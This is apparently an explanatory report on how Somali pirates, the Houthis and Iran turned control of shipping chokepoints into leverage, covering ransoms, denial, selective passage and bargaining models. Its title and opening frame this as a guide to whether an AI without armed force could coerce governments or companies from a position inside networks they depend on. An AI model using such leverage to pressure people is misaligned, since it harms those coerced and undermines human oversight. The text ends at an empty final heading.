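# How Somali pirates and the Houthis gained leverage over shipping lanes, and what this implies for an AI without an armed force

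## The two waterways and the groups that attacked ships there

Somali pirates and Yemen's Houthi movement are non-state armed groups, meaning that they use force but are not a recognised government. Both have attacked merchant ships on the sea route between Asia and Europe. The pirates seize ships and crews for ransom. The Houthis fire missiles and drones at ships, and use the threat of further attacks to press political demands. Neither group has recognised authority over any sea, and the navies that opposed them were far stronger. Shipping companies nevertheless paid the pirates ransoms, and from late 2023 they sent most of their Red Sea traffic round Africa to avoid the Houthis. The two cases are also relevant to whether an AI system with no armed force could coerce governments or companies from a position inside a network that they depend on. The answer depends on how the two groups gained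 their leverage, which owes much to where they live.

### The route and its alternative

A container ship taking the short route from Singapore to Rotterdam crosses the Indian Ocean, passes the tip of the Horn of Africa and enters the Gulf of Aden, between Yemen to the north and Somalia to the south. At the western end of the gulf, the ship turns north through the Bab el-Mandeb strait into the Red Sea. It sails roughly 2,000 kilometres up the Red Sea, then reaches the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal, where Egypt charges a toll. The Somali basin is the part of the Indian Ocean east of Somalia, outside the gulf.

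The Bab el-Mandeb lies between Yemen on one side and Djibouti and Eritrea on the other. The US Energy Information Administration gives its width as 18 miles at the narrowest point, which limits tankers to one inbound and one outbound channel, each two miles wide. The island of Perim, in the strait, is less than two miles from the Yemeni shore and about 13 miles from Djibouti (Altman, 2026, *Hangars On Key Bab al-Mandeb Strait Island Airfield Obliterated*). A second island, Zuqar, lies about 80 miles further north, roughly four miles from the northbound shipping lane.

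The strait is a chokepoint, a narrow passage that much traffic uses because every alternative costs far more. The Suez Canal is another, and ships sailing between Asia and Europe through the Red Sea need both. *Maritime Chokepoints and Risks to Global Shipping and Energy Security* (Coates Ulrichsen and Krane, 2026) cites a list by the consultancy Rystad Energy that treats the two as a single chokepoint with a stage at each end of the Red Sea. The container ship *Ever Given* blocked the route at the northern end for six days after it ran aground in the canal in March 2021. The Houthis are based near the southern end.

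Saudi Arabia has a pipeline from its eastern coast to the Red Sea. A tanker that loads there can go north to Europe without coming near the Bab el-Mandeb, but one bound for Asia has to go south through the strait or take a very long detour. This mattered more in 2026, because Iran had effectively shut the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. A fifth of the world's oil used to pass through Hormuz, according to the Reuters report that KSL published as *Yemen's Houthis reach strategic island at mouth of vital shipping lane*, and Saudi Arabia came to rely on the Red Sea instead.

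Everyone else can sail round the Cape of Good Hope, near the southern tip of Africa. That route crosses open sea and avoids canal fees, but Coates Ulrichsen and Krane report that the diversion added about ten days to the average journey. According to EIA (2026), oil shipments through the Bab el-Mandeb fell from 9.3 million barrels a day in 2023, nearly 12% of all oil moving by sea, to 4.1 million in 2024, the first full year of Houthi attacks. Over the same period, the flow round the Cape rose from 6.2 million to 9.3 million barrels a day. That increase was smaller than the drop in the strait, and part of the gap is probably Saudi oil that went to the Red Sea by pipeline and left northwards. Shipments of liquefied natural gas through the strait fell from 4.2 billion cubic feet a day to almost none.

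Ships that take the longer route from the Persian Gulf region around the Cape sail down the African side of the Indian Ocean, past Somalia. *Somali Piracy in 2026 is Not Just a Resurgence*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, lists this extra traffic among the reasons pirates found more targets in 2026.

### The Somali pirates

Somali piracy grew out of the collapse of the Somali state in the 1990s. Coates Ulrichsen and Krane trace the first notable case to 1994, when 26 men posing as coastguards hijacked a cargo vessel, the *Bonsella*, and used it to attack other ships in the Gulf of Aden. By 2000 there were 23 recorded incidents in a year. Most of the later pirates came from Puntland, a semi-autonomous region at the tip of the Horn with one coast on the gulf and another on the Somali basin. According to RUSI, they first targeted foreign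 fishing vessels and dhows (traditional trading boats), which they accused of plundering Somali waters, and they served as a sort of local coastguard where the state provided none. This account seems partly right, though the men who took the *Bonsella* were already using the coastguard's role as a disguise. The groups soon found that attacking merchant ships was much more profitable.

Hijacking merchant ships for ransom became a business in about 2005. Attacks more than doubled in 2007, after the fall of the Union of Islamic Courts, an Islamist movement that had briefly ruled Somalia's capital, Mogadishu. They doubled again in 2008. At the peak, from 2009 to 2011, the International Maritime Bureau (IMB), the shipping industry's piracy watchdog, recorded more than 200 attacks a year, according to MarineLink's *Somali Piracy Activity Hits 10-Year High* (2026). The pirates typically launch skiffs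 (small, fast boats) from a captured dhow or fishing vessel that serves as a "mother ship". They usually carry automatic rifles and rocket-propelled grenades, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026), which summarises the IMB's mid-year report.

RUSI counts more than 200 hijackings by Somali pirates in over 1,000 attacks between 2005 and 2011. *Pirate Trails*, a joint study by the World Bank, Interpol and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, reports 179 hijackings and more than $400 million in ransoms between April 2005 and December 2012. By either count, roughly one attack in five succeeded, a high rate for men in small boats.

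Somali piracy then collapsed in the first half of 2012 under pressure from naval patrols, armed guards and more careful seamanship. By RUSI's count, pirates hijacked only three commercial vessels off the Horn of Africa over almost 14 years. They returned briefly in late 2023 and 2024, but collected a ransom for only one of the ships they took, the *Abdullah*.

The present wave began in late April 2026. By 23 September pirates had seized six commercial vessels and still held four of them, with more than 60 seafarers. They seized three off Puntland's east coast and three on the Yemeni side of the Gulf of Aden. They then held all six at different places along the Puntland shore, which suggests several groups with no single command. Xinhua's *Int'l maritime body urges vigilance amid resurgence of Somalia piracy* (2026) reports that the IMB counted eight hijackings from January to September. The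 counts may differ because RUSI counts hijacked dhows and fishing vessels separately.

The revival is still small compared with the peak. The IMB logged 13 incidents off Somalia in the first seven months of 2026, against five in all of 2025. But Somali pirates accounted for 94% of all crew members taken hostage worldwide up to September, and the attacks have continued. On 28 November six armed men boarded the container ship *Marsa Virgo* in the Gulf of Aden. The crew shut themselves in the citadel, a fortified room on board, and the pirates left for reasons the authorities have not disclosed. Pirates seized the tanker *Asana* on 17 July and still held it at the end of November, according to *Pirates Abandon Containership in Gulf of Aden, All Crew Safe* (Schuler, 2026).

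### The Houthis

Unlike the Somali pirates, the Houthis have an army, control a capital city and rule most of Yemen's population. They call themselves Ansar Allah, "supporters of God", but are more commonly known by the name of the family that leads them. The movement developed in the 1990s among Zaydi Shia Muslims in Saada, a province on the Saudi border, and fought the Yemeni state in a series of wars between 2004 and 2010. In late 2014 its fighters seized the capital, Sanaa, and much of northern Yemen. A Saudi-led coalition intervened in March 2015 on behalf of the internationally recognised government (Xinhua, *Houthis report intensified airstrikes, missile attacks across Yemen*, 2026), but years of bombing failed to dislodge the Houthis.

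The Houthis' territory reaches the Red Sea in the province of Hodeidah. The port of Hodeidah brings in goods and aid for millions of people, and nearby Ras Isa is the main port for fuel. The Houthis attacked shipping from this part of Yemen between November 2023 and November 2025. A truce the United Nations brokered in 2022 largely held on land until the war with Saudi Arabia resumed in July 2026, according to *Houthis Threaten Saudi Red Sea Ports As Coalition Mounts 'Military Response'* (Abouhassira and Tolba, 2026). The Houthis declared an embargo on Saudi Arabia that same month (Rahman, 2026, *Bab Al Mandeb ship traffic slumps 56% since Houthis' Saudi embargo*).

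In September the Houthis pushed down the coast to the strait and took the port of Mokha and the islands of Perim and Zuqar. They had lost Perim in 2015 to the United Arab Emirates and its Yemeni allies. Reports conflict on whether they have held it continuously since retaking it. Altman, drawing on the risk analyst Mohammed Albasha, reports a garrison of fewer than 100 men there from September onwards. The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026) reports that government forces were in the area until 15 November, when they withdrew to defend Aden, allowing the Houthis to return. In both accounts, the Houthis ended up with the Yemeni side of the strait.

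Iran supports the Houthis, but how far it directs them is less clear. Iran calls them an ally and says they are "not a proxy". In September, however, Yemeni, Iranian and regional sources told Reuters that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had directly guided the advance on the strait. Two Iranian sources added that Iran had told the group to step up its attacks on Saudi Arabia and had promised more money, weapons and senior officers. Reuters did not name any of the sources. The Yemeni government has a motive to present its enemy as an Iranian instrument, but that does not explain why Iranian sources made these claims. Iran probably had real influence over the timing and scale of this offensive, but the evidence does not show that the Houthis act only on Iranian orders.

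The two groups, which face each other across the Gulf of Aden, may also be linked. RUSI mentions unconfirmed reports that the Houthis have given Somali pirates training, equipment and money. If the reports are true, the link is recent, because the pirates built their business long before the Houthis held Sanaa.

### The parties to a voyage

An attack on a merchant ship usually hurts others besides its owner. One example is the *Marsa Virgo*, which pirates boarded off Yemen. Associated Press' *Armed men hijack UAE-owned cargo ship off Somali coast heightening diplomatic tensions* (2026) identifies the owner as Marsa Ocean Shipping, a company in the United Arab Emirates. The ship flies the Panamanian flag and was carrying containers of undisclosed cargo.

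The owner supplies the ship and hires the crew, directly or through a manager. Often another company, the charterer, uses the ship. Under a time charter, the charterer takes the ship for a period, pays a daily rate, buys the fuel and tells the master where to go. Under a voyage charter, it pays for a single trip, and the owner usually pays for the fuel. The type of charter largely determines who pays for a detour when a route becomes dangerous, but not always who decides on one. Time charters commonly contain a war clause that lets the owner or the master refuse an order to enter waters they reasonably judge unsafe.

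The flag state is the country where a ship is registered. Its law applies on board on the high seas, and in principle it protects the ship. But many owners register their ships in countries such as Panama or Liberia, which have very large registered fleets and no navy able to escort them. The crew usually come from other countries, and their governments and families have their own reasons to want a captured crew released quickly.

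The cargo generally belongs to someone other than the shipowner. A tanker may carry oil for one trader, who can resell it while the ship is at sea, whereas a large container ship carries goods for thousands of customers who have no say in the route.

Insurers back all of them. One policy covers the hull and another covers the cargo. A protection and indemnity (P&I) club, which is a mutual association of shipowners, covers the owner's liability to others, including injured crew. Ordinary hull policies exclude war, so owners buy separate cover for it and pay an additional war-risk premium, quoted as a percentage of the ship's value, to enter a dangerous area. The insurer therefore has to price the risk of an attack in advance, and the owner or charterer has to decide whether the voyage is still worth making at that price.

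### Timeline, 2005 to December 2026

| Period | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2008 | Somali groups turn to hijacking merchant ships for ransom | RUSI |
| 2009–2011 | Somali piracy reaches its peak | MarineLink |
| 2012 to late 2023 | Somali hijackings almost cease | RUSI |
| Late 2014 to March 2015 | The Houthis seize Sanaa; a Saudi-led coalition intervenes | Xinhua |
| 2022 | The UN brokers a truce in Yemen | Abouhassira and Tolba |
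| November 2023 to November 2025 | The Houthis attack ships in the Red Sea | Coates Ulrichsen and Krane |
| Late 2023 to 2024 | Somali pirates briefly return | RUSI |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel begin air strikes on Iran, which goes on to shut Hormuz | KSL |
| Late April 2026 | Somali pirates begin a new run of hijackings | RUSI |
| July 2026 | The Yemen truce ends and the Houthis resume war with Saudi Arabia | Abouhassira and Tolba |
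| September 2026 | The Houthis take Mokha, Perim and Zuqar | Altman |
| 15 November 2026 | Yemeni government forces withdraw from the Bab el-Mandeb area | The Maritime Executive |
| 28 November 2026 | Pirates board the *Marsa Virgo* and abandon it | Schuler |
| 5 December 2026 | The Houthis report 91 air and missile strikes in 24 hours and claim attacks on Riyadh and the Farasan Islands | Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthis report 8 killed, 10 injured in fresh Saudi airstrikes* (2026) |

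## What it takes to hold a chokepoint without owning it

A strait's value as a chokepoint depends on how much the alternatives cost. If ships can cheaply avoid the strait, an attacker there has almost nothing to bargain with, however narrow the water is. The alternative is usually another route, but it can also be a pipeline, a stockpile or a different supplier.

An attacker also needs adjacency, which is Eiran's term for the location, access and weapons to do sustained harm at the chokepoint (*Why do some limited regional conflicts in the maritime domain have global consequences?*, 2026). Eiran compares two wars in which the sea was a minor front. In 2006 the Lebanese movement Hezbollah struck an Israeli warship, and insurance for voyages to Israel rose to about 1% of a ship's value, but world shipping carried on as before. After the Houthis began attacking ships in late 2023, container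 traffic through the Red Sea fell by about 90% within months.

Eiran attributes the difference to the chokepoint, which probably explains most of it. But two cases are not enough to isolate one cause, and these two differed in other ways. The Houthis attacked 113 merchant ships between November 2023 and February 2025, whereas Hezbollah hit only one, by mistake, in a war that lasted only weeks.

### Capture, denial and selective passage

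Capture means seizing a ship and its crew for ransom. The attackers must board the ship, take control before the crew can lock themselves in, and hold ship and crew where rescuers will not go. Each capture earns them at most what the ship's owner and insurers will pay. They can fail often and still profit, as the Somali pirates did when roughly one attack in five succeeded.

Denial means making a passage too dangerous or costly to use. The attacker has to hit ships, or seem likely to, often enough that owners expect the passage to cost them more than the detour. It can do this without controlling the water or stopping every ship. Aarathi Krishnan, who runs a risk advisory firm, told The Jerusalem Post in *Houthi threats at Bab al-Mandab Strait drive up oil prices* that pressure on a chokepoint can work without physically closing it. The day before that interview, in July 2026, three vessels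 in the southern Red Sea turned back rather than approach the strait. Denial earns the attacker no money directly, because an owner who sends a ship around Africa spends the money on fuel and crew. The attacker has to gain by harming an enemy, or by winning a concession from someone who wants the harm to end.

Selective passage, letting some ships through and threatening others, requires the most from the holder. The holder has to find out who owns a ship and where it is going, tell owners the rule, attack some of the ships that break it and reliably spare those that comply. In return, it can collect fees, reward friends and keep its own supplies moving. Heerman and Wessel (2026) point out in *Chokepoints and coercion* that a state can gain influence over trade this way without stopping it.

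In the sixteenth century, according to an essay on ZNetwork, the Portuguese made Asian merchants in the Indian Ocean carry passes called *cartazes* and pay duties at Portuguese customs houses. They later granted passes to rulers in exchange for concessions. The system depended on catching ships that sailed without a pass. In 1566 a pepper fleet from Aceh, on Sumatra, reached the Red Sea under the protection of Ottoman war galleys, and growing numbers of traders then found their own ways round the controls.

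A group can combine these methods. The Houthis seized a car carrier, the *Galaxy Leader*, in November 2023 and held its crew until January 2025, while firing on other ships.

### Weaponized interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power, *Weaponized Interdependence* by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019), concerns governments. It starts from how economic networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to the members that already have the most connections, so a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Leaving a hub is hard for any one user unless many others leave too. One example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that carries payment instructions between banks. It served about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

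A state with power over such a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. It can also cut others off from the hub or penalise them for using it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

Farrell and Newman argue that to exploit a hub, a state must have "physical or legal jurisdiction" over it, and laws and agencies able to use it. They test this on SWIFT and the internet. The United States, acting with its European allies, could obtain SWIFT's data and have SWIFT exclude other countries' banks. On the internet, it collected vast amounts of information from American companies and cables, but had no agency or law to make those companies cut off other states. The European Union had SWIFT on its territory but no equivalent of the US Treasury's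 sanctions office, and it controlled SWIFT only when its member states agreed unanimously.

The Somali pirates and the Houthis have no legal jurisdiction over the shipping lanes, so a strict reading of the theory excludes them. Farrell and Newman allow only that others "may still be able to play a disruptive role". Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept more loosely, so that any "actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage. This definition fits the Houthis better, but it leaves open what an actor without jurisdiction can do.

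The part about hubs still applies in full. The Bab el-Mandeb became a hub because of geography and a canal rather than the growth of a network, but avoiding it costs the same whether a navy or a militia is threatening the ships.

The chokepoint effect still exists, but is weaker, when it depends on missile range instead of legal jurisdiction. When a government with legal power over SWIFT orders it to cut off a bank, SWIFT complies. The Houthis have no such power over shipping companies and can only make it dangerous to disobey them. Each attack uses up a weapon and may expose the launch site, many attacks miss, and the effect fades once shipowners stop expecting more.

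The panopticon effect largely disappears, because no hub collects shipping data and passes it to the attackers. Merchant ships broadcast their identity and position by radio transponder, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the signal. But a crew can turn the transponder off, and the signal does not show who owns the cargo.

An armed group can threaten a strait without legislation or a sanctions office. But to let only some ships through, it needs someone to decide which ships may pass, and fighters who obey. The Houthis have a government and an army to do that. The pirates appear to work in separate groups, so no group could have promised a shipowner that the others would leave a ship alone. This may help explain why they ransomed captured ships instead of selling safe passage.

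### The Somali pirates on the open ocean

Mother ships let the pirates hunt far out in the Indian Ocean, where merchant ships have plenty of room to change course. That water is not a chokepoint if we define one by the cost of substitutes. The Gulf of Aden is part of a chokepoint, because every ship going between the Indian Ocean and Suez has to sail through it. Many owners knew the danger there but still sent their ships because the detour cost more, so the pirates continued to have targets.

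The pirates did not need the chokepoint. Between April and September 2026, they made half of their seizures of commercial ships outside the gulf. The size of a ransom did not depend on the cost of a detour, because an owner pays for the return of a ship and crew, which are worth the same to the owner wherever the pirates caught them. The pirates exploited busy waters, some of which were in a chokepoint, but they never held the chokepoint.

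The pirates also turned little of the disruption they caused into income. Eiran cites a World Bank estimate that piracy cost the world economy about $18 billion a year, including insurance and rerouting. Ransoms averaged around $50 million a year from 2005 to 2012. Even if the best years brought in several times that, ransoms were a tiny fraction of the cost to everyone else, and the pirates had no way to charge anyone for the rest.

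### The *Ever Given*

The *Ever Given* ran aground in 2021 and blocked the Suez Canal more completely than the Houthis have ever blocked the Bab el-Mandeb, but the blockage gave nobody leverage. The owner and crew wanted the ship afloat as much as anyone did. They also could not have offered to end the blockage for a price, because when it ended depended on how quickly salvage crews could free the hull.

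Farrell and Newman describe a similar accident in 2008, when a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables off Egypt and shut down much of the internet in the Middle East and South Asia. A saboteur who did the same on purpose could make demands, but could not offer to end the outage without a way to repair the cables. The saboteur could only offer to leave other cables alone. A blackmailer's leverage therefore comes from harm it can still inflict or withhold, and damage it cannot undo adds to this only by making the next threat more believable.

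### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Unlike the Somali pirates and the Houthis, Iran is a recognised state with a full set of ministries and a long coast on the Strait of Hormuz, which it shares with Oman. It closed the strait to most traffic at the end of February 2026. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Lessons from the Strait of Hormuz crisis*, daily traffic fell from around 150 ships to fewer than 20, and the price of oil climbed towards $120 a barrel. There was no detour by sea, so the main substitute was stored oil. Importing countries released 400 million barrels from their reserves, about 20 days of the strait's normal flow.

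Farrell and Newman had described oil as a market with too many sellers to have a single point of control, though they noted the risk at Hormuz in a footnote. In 2026 buyers could turn to other sellers, but they were all competing for the same oil, so the price rose for everyone.

Iran soon moved from blocking ships to letting selected ones through. Its forces told ships to give details of their crew and cargo to intermediaries of the Revolutionary Guards, then go round Larak Island instead of through the middle of the strait, according to Fortune (2026). At least two ships reportedly paid the equivalent of $2 million in Chinese yuan. By early May Iran had set up an agency to vet and tax ships (Schreck, McHugh and Bynum, 2026). Owners had to send it a form listing the ship's origin, destination, flag, registered owner and manager, and the nationalities of its crew, according to Heerman and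 Wessel. Iran was thus using the threat of force to obtain the kind of information that the United States gets from its hubs by law. In August a parliamentary committee approved a provision for charging fees, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Iranian MPs advance plan to charge Hormuz ships* (2026).

Being a state also gave Iran more to lose. It exports its oil through Hormuz, and in mid-April the United States imposed a naval blockade there. Foreign Affairs' *For Iran, Hormuz Is More a Weakness Than a Weapon* (2026) cites this as evidence that the strait was a liability for Iran. The Houthis have no comparable oil exports to lose, although they import food and fuel by sea.

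Eiran argues that armed groups are more likely than states to exploit a chokepoint because such consequences deter them less. Eiran contrasts them with Iran, which left Hormuz open when Israel and the United States attacked the country in 2025. The article appeared on 2 March 2026, days after Iran closed the strait. Fear of the consequences may still explain why Iran waited, but a state in a serious enough war will accept them.

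Even Iran's hold on the strait is incomplete. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that the ships still trying to cross were using a narrow corridor off Oman, which US forces patrol. The 6% figure counts only ships that broadcast their position, so it makes the strait look much more tightly shut than it is. Gulf producers have been exporting oil on tankers with their transponders off, as Tan (2026) noted in September in *Vessels trickle through Strait of Hormuz as Middle East conflict persists*. EconoTimes put oil flows in early December at 10 to 12 million barrels a day, at least half the normal 20 million.

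### From disruption to bargaining

The power to disrupt lets its holder harm others. To bargain with that power, the holder also needs a demand that someone can meet, a threat that they believe, and a credible promise that the harm will stop if they give in.

A shipowner deciding whether to pay for safe passage shows how these fit together. Let *D* be the extra cost of the best alternative route and *L* the loss if an attack succeeds. Let *p* be the chance of a successful attack on a ship that refuses to pay, and *q* the chance for a ship that has paid. Leaving aside the danger to the crew, the most that the owner should pay is

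min(*D*, *pL*) − *qL*

or the cheaper of the detour and the risk of running the strait unpaid, less the risk that remains after paying. Suppose the detour costs $1 million, an attack would cost $50 million, and the chance of one is 4% without payment and 1% with it. Running the strait unpaid then carries an expected loss of $2 million, so the detour is the cheaper way to refuse. The owner should pay up to $500,000, which is the $1 million detour less $500,000 of remaining risk. If payment made no difference to the danger, the result would be negative, and the ship would go round Africa however frightening the threat. A cheap detour also caps the fee. At Hormuz, where the only alternative is to give up the voyage, $2 million for a large tanker was a price that some owners would pay.

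Iran had more trouble making its promise of safe passage credible. In a June memorandum, the United States made a real concession by letting Iran manage the strait for the time being. Fortune (2026) reported that within days Iran declared the strait closed again, citing Israeli attacks on Lebanon. The United States disputed that it was closed, and dozens of ships did pass that weekend, but far fewer than before the war. Shipowners had little reason to rely on a promise that could lapse because of what Israel did in Lebanon.

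Capturing a ship avoids much of this difficulty. Pirates who already hold a ship don't need to convince anyone that they could attack it, and the owner can see whether they have released it. Somali pirates had far less power to disrupt shipping than Iran, but they could close a deal more easily.

Political demands are harder to enforce, because the people harmed often cannot grant them. The Houthis said their attacks, which began in 2023, were meant to pressure Israel over the war in Gaza. Eiran cites a Bank of Israel study that found no effect on Israel's economy. Egypt could not end the war, but its revenue from the Suez Canal fell from $10.25 billion in 2023 to $3.99 billion in 2024.

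In July 2026, a Houthi official warned that the group would close the Bab el-Mandeb if Saudi Arabia kept attacking Yemen, according to Nakhoul (2026) in *After Hormuz, Iran Turns to Red Sea Gateway as New Pressure Point*. This time the demand was clear, Saudi Arabia could meet it, and the threat was believable. On 20 July the Houthis announced a blockade of Saudi shipping, according to Chatham House's *The Houthi Red Sea blockade* (2026). But Saudi Arabia was still bombing Yemen in December. It may have doubted that one concession would satisfy the Houthis, or judged that giving in would be worse than the blockade.

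## How Somali pirates turned captured ships into ransom

A ransom was easier to obtain than a political concession, but it still took money and organisation. The pirates had to pay for an expedition, hold a ship and its crew for months, and agree a price with an owner who had a strong incentive to understate what they could pay.

### The evidence on ransoms

*Pirate Trails*, a 2013 study by the World Bank and its partners, is the fullest account of this business. The researchers interviewed more than 30 people who had taken part in piracy, mostly ordinary crewmen rather than organisers. They also spoke to police, naval officers, bankers and the London law firms that act for shipowners. They repeatedly asked to visit the United Arab Emirates, a main transit point for money entering and leaving Somalia, but never got there.

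Somali pirates collected an estimated $339 million to $413 million in ransoms from April 2005 to December 2012. The low figure counts only payments of known size. The high figure adds estimates for the rest, calculated with a linear equation from the ship's size, the type of cargo, the length of the negotiation, and the crew's size and nationality. Missing values were replaced with the average.

The study behind these totals lists 109 known payments in 154 cases, which should leave 45 to estimate, but it lists 55 as missing. The mistake does not change the totals much, because the estimated payments make up less than a fifth of the high figure.

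The 154 cases are the ships that pirates released for a ransom, roughly six in seven of the 179 they hijacked. In most of the other hijackings, the pirates released the ship without a ransom, lost it to a navy, or probably kept it as a mother ship.

### Paying for an expedition

For the cheapest expeditions, relatives pooled what they had, such as a weapon or a ladder, and spent no more than about $300. These expeditions rarely captured a ship. A more serious expedition with two skiffs cost about $30,000, according to the World Bank study. Usually several investors put in $5,000 to $10,000 each and shared 25% to 30% of the ransom in proportion to their stakes. A few rich financiers paid for everything themselves and took 50% to 75% of the ransom.

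These were good odds for investors. The average ransom in 2010 was $3.67 million, so their 30% share would have been $1.1 million. At $30,000 an expedition, they needed a ransom from only about one expedition in 37 to break even. They might have had to wait a year for the money, but they stayed on land and ran little risk of arrest.

Some financiers had plenty of money in foreign banks but very little cash in Somalia. One way to get cash was to find a Somali merchant who needed goods from abroad. The financier bought the goods from a foreign account and had them shipped to the merchant, who repaid the financier in banknotes, so no money had to cross the border.

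The investors gave the cash to a pirate leader, who hired the men and bought weapons, fuel, food and khat, a leaf that many Somalis chew as a stimulant. The researchers interviewed one recruit in custody, an unemployed man who fished occasionally. His cousin, a successful pirate, drove him from Mogadishu to Bosaso, on Puntland's north coast, where for two or three weeks he got whatever he wanted by using his cousin's name. He then waited two months for another boat in Garacad, a small port further south. He had been at sea for two weeks when the crew of a British warship arrested him, and he said he was glad to see the ship.

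### Taking the ship

The hijacking of the tanker *Honour 25* in April 2026 shows how pirates use a mother ship. *Update on the Piracy Incidents off the Northern Coast of Somalia*, by EUNAVFOR, the European Union's anti-piracy naval force, reports that pirates first took a fishing vessel, the *Alkhary 2*. A day later, they seized the tanker about 28 nautical miles to the south-east, then let the fishing vessel go.

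A hijacked merchant ship can serve the same purpose. Pirates took the cargo ship *Sward* on 26 April with 15 Syrians and two Indians on board. They then used it to capture at least two Iranian fishing boats and another cargo ship, the *Lutuf*, according to *Somali pirates free hijacked vessel* (AFP via Geo News, 2026). Because a mother ship like this carries hostages, a warship can hardly fire on it as it could on an empty skiff.

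The first pirate to board a ship took the greatest risk, so he could earn a bonus of up to $10,000, as could a pirate who brought his own weapon or ladder. The group needed at least one member who could speak some English and read the ship's papers.

Ships without armed guards were easier to seize. The tanker *Asana* had no armed security team when pirates seized it in July 2026, according to MarineLink's *Armed Assailants Seize Chemical Tanker Off Yemen* (2026). But getting aboard was not always enough. The men who boarded the *Marsa Virgo* took control of the ship, according to a Puntland police official cited in Garowe Online's *Somali Pirates Release UAE-Owned Cargo Ship in Gulf of Aden, Crew Safe* (2026). Because the crew was locked in the citadel, however, the pirates had no hostages and probably nobody to sail the ship to Somalia.

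### Holding the ship on credit

The pirates make the crew sail to an anchorage close to the Somali shore, where local power holders tolerate or protect them. A separate militia then takes over guard duty. Cooks feed the pirates and the hostages, and traders bring khat and alcohol. Hardly anyone gets paid at this stage, because the pirates have no income until the ransom arrives.

Traders supplied the pirates on credit. Pirates told World Bank researchers that these suppliers wrote down every meal and drink and charged up to 100% interest. A pirate who took $10 of phone credit owed $20. Khat that sold for $20 to $50 a kilogram in coastal towns cost pirates as much as $100. A bookkeeper collected the debts on payday, before the men could spend their share on anything else. Because the suppliers were lending to the pirates, they also stood to gain if the hijacking ended in a ransom.

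The groups also fined pirates who broke their rules. A document from a 2011 UN conference lists fines of $5,000 for falling asleep on watch and $10,000 for refusing an order. A pirate who mistreated the crew would be fined $5,000 and dismissed. The researchers also heard about such fines from the commander of the EU naval force, but could not establish how many groups imposed them.

After paying fines and debts, some men had almost nothing left and soon went back to sea. This suited the financiers, who always needed new crews.

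### Negotiating

When the ship reaches the coast, a negotiator comes aboard, sometimes with someone who appraises the ship. The negotiator is often called the interpreter and earns $10,000 to $20,000 per ship. Andrew Mwangura, who ran a seafarers' assistance programme in East Africa, said some negotiators were well known and had taken part in more than 20 negotiations.

A London law firm might start working for the shipowner within 30 minutes of a hijacking. It advised on whether a payment was legal, helped arrange its delivery, kept in touch with the crew's families and sometimes conducted the negotiation. The firms said the shipowner usually stayed in charge of the talks. Owners could insure against piracy through their hull or war-risk policies, or buy a separate kidnap-and-ransom policy to cover the crew's release. The separate policy suited owners who wanted a high limit for ransom payments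 or found the extra charge on their other policies too expensive.

In the cases of the *Pompei* and the *CEC Future*, the pirates' negotiator reportedly accepted a separate payment for himself by bank transfer. An owner could use such a payment to get a faster or cheaper settlement at the pirates' expense. This is probably one reason financiers preferred to have people on board who could follow the talks in English.

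### What determined the price

Only the pirates can return a hijacked ship and its crew, and in practice only the owner will pay for them, so there is no market price. Both sides gain from any ransom above what the pirates could otherwise make from the ship and below what its return is worth to the owner. These two limits may be millions of dollars apart.

Only the owner knows the upper limit on the ransom. Asking doesn't help the pirates, because every owner will claim to be poor. They can learn more by making the owner wait.

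Suppose some owners would pay up to *H* to get a ship back and others only up to *L*, and the pirates cannot tell which kind they are dealing with. They open with a high demand, *P*, but everyone expects them to come down to *L* if the owner holds out. A later release is worth only a fraction, *δ*, of an immediate one, because the ship earns nothing at anchor and the crew are in danger. A rich owner gains *H* − *P* by paying at once and *δ*(*H* − *L*) by holding out. The most that the pirates can get at once is therefore

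*P* = *H* − *δ*(*H* − *L*)

If *H* is $6 million, *L* is $2 million and *δ* is three quarters, the rich owner will pay up to $3 million immediately. The poorer owner cannot pay that, so it waits and pays $2 million. Waiting is believable evidence that an owner has less money, because a rich owner loses more by waiting.

The formula also shows why pirates threaten the crew. Threats make the wait harder for the owner to bear, which lowers *δ*. If *δ* falls from three quarters to a half, the rich owner will pay $4 million instead of $3 million, although it is no richer than before. But waiting is also expensive for the pirates, who have to pay guards and whose debts at the shop keep growing. If the owner knows this, it has another reason to hold out.

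Real negotiations were messier, and some lasted more than a year. The formula also compares owners who face the same pirates at the same time, so it cannot explain why ransoms rose over the years. The average rose from $1.44 million in 2008 to $2.2 million in 2009, $3.67 million in 2010 and $5.04 million in 2011, even though negotiations were getting longer, which on its own should have lowered ransoms.

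One likely explanation is that other pirates learned from each large payment what owners could afford. A group that hears a similar ship fetched $5 million has little reason to open at $2 million or to believe an owner who claims to have only $2 million. An owner who pays quickly saves their own crew but raises the price for the next owner. The pirates may also have been catching more valuable ships, which would also have raised the average ransom.

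An insurer has more reason than a single owner to keep ransoms low, because it will probably have to pay for other hijackings, and a high ransom today costs it more later. It therefore has good reason to hire experienced negotiators and start with low offers, even when the owner would rather pay quickly. Insurance can also raise ransoms, because a policy with a high limit gives the owner more to pay with. If the pirates learn of the limit, they have little reason to ask for less. Insurers may have kept ransoms lower than they would otherwise have been, but the average still more than tripled in three years.

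The pirates also built up a stock of ships. In 2010 they captured 50 and released only 24 for ransom, and at the end of the year they still held 28. Ransoms for these ships help to explain why 2011 was their best year for income, at more than $151 million, even though they captured only 31 ships that year.

Hijackings fell in 2012 and then almost ceased for more than a decade, because the financiers' men could no longer get aboard enough ships. The financiers could still afford boats, and the World Bank study had warned that the fall might be only "a temporary break" because they had so much money saved.

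### Delivering and dividing the money

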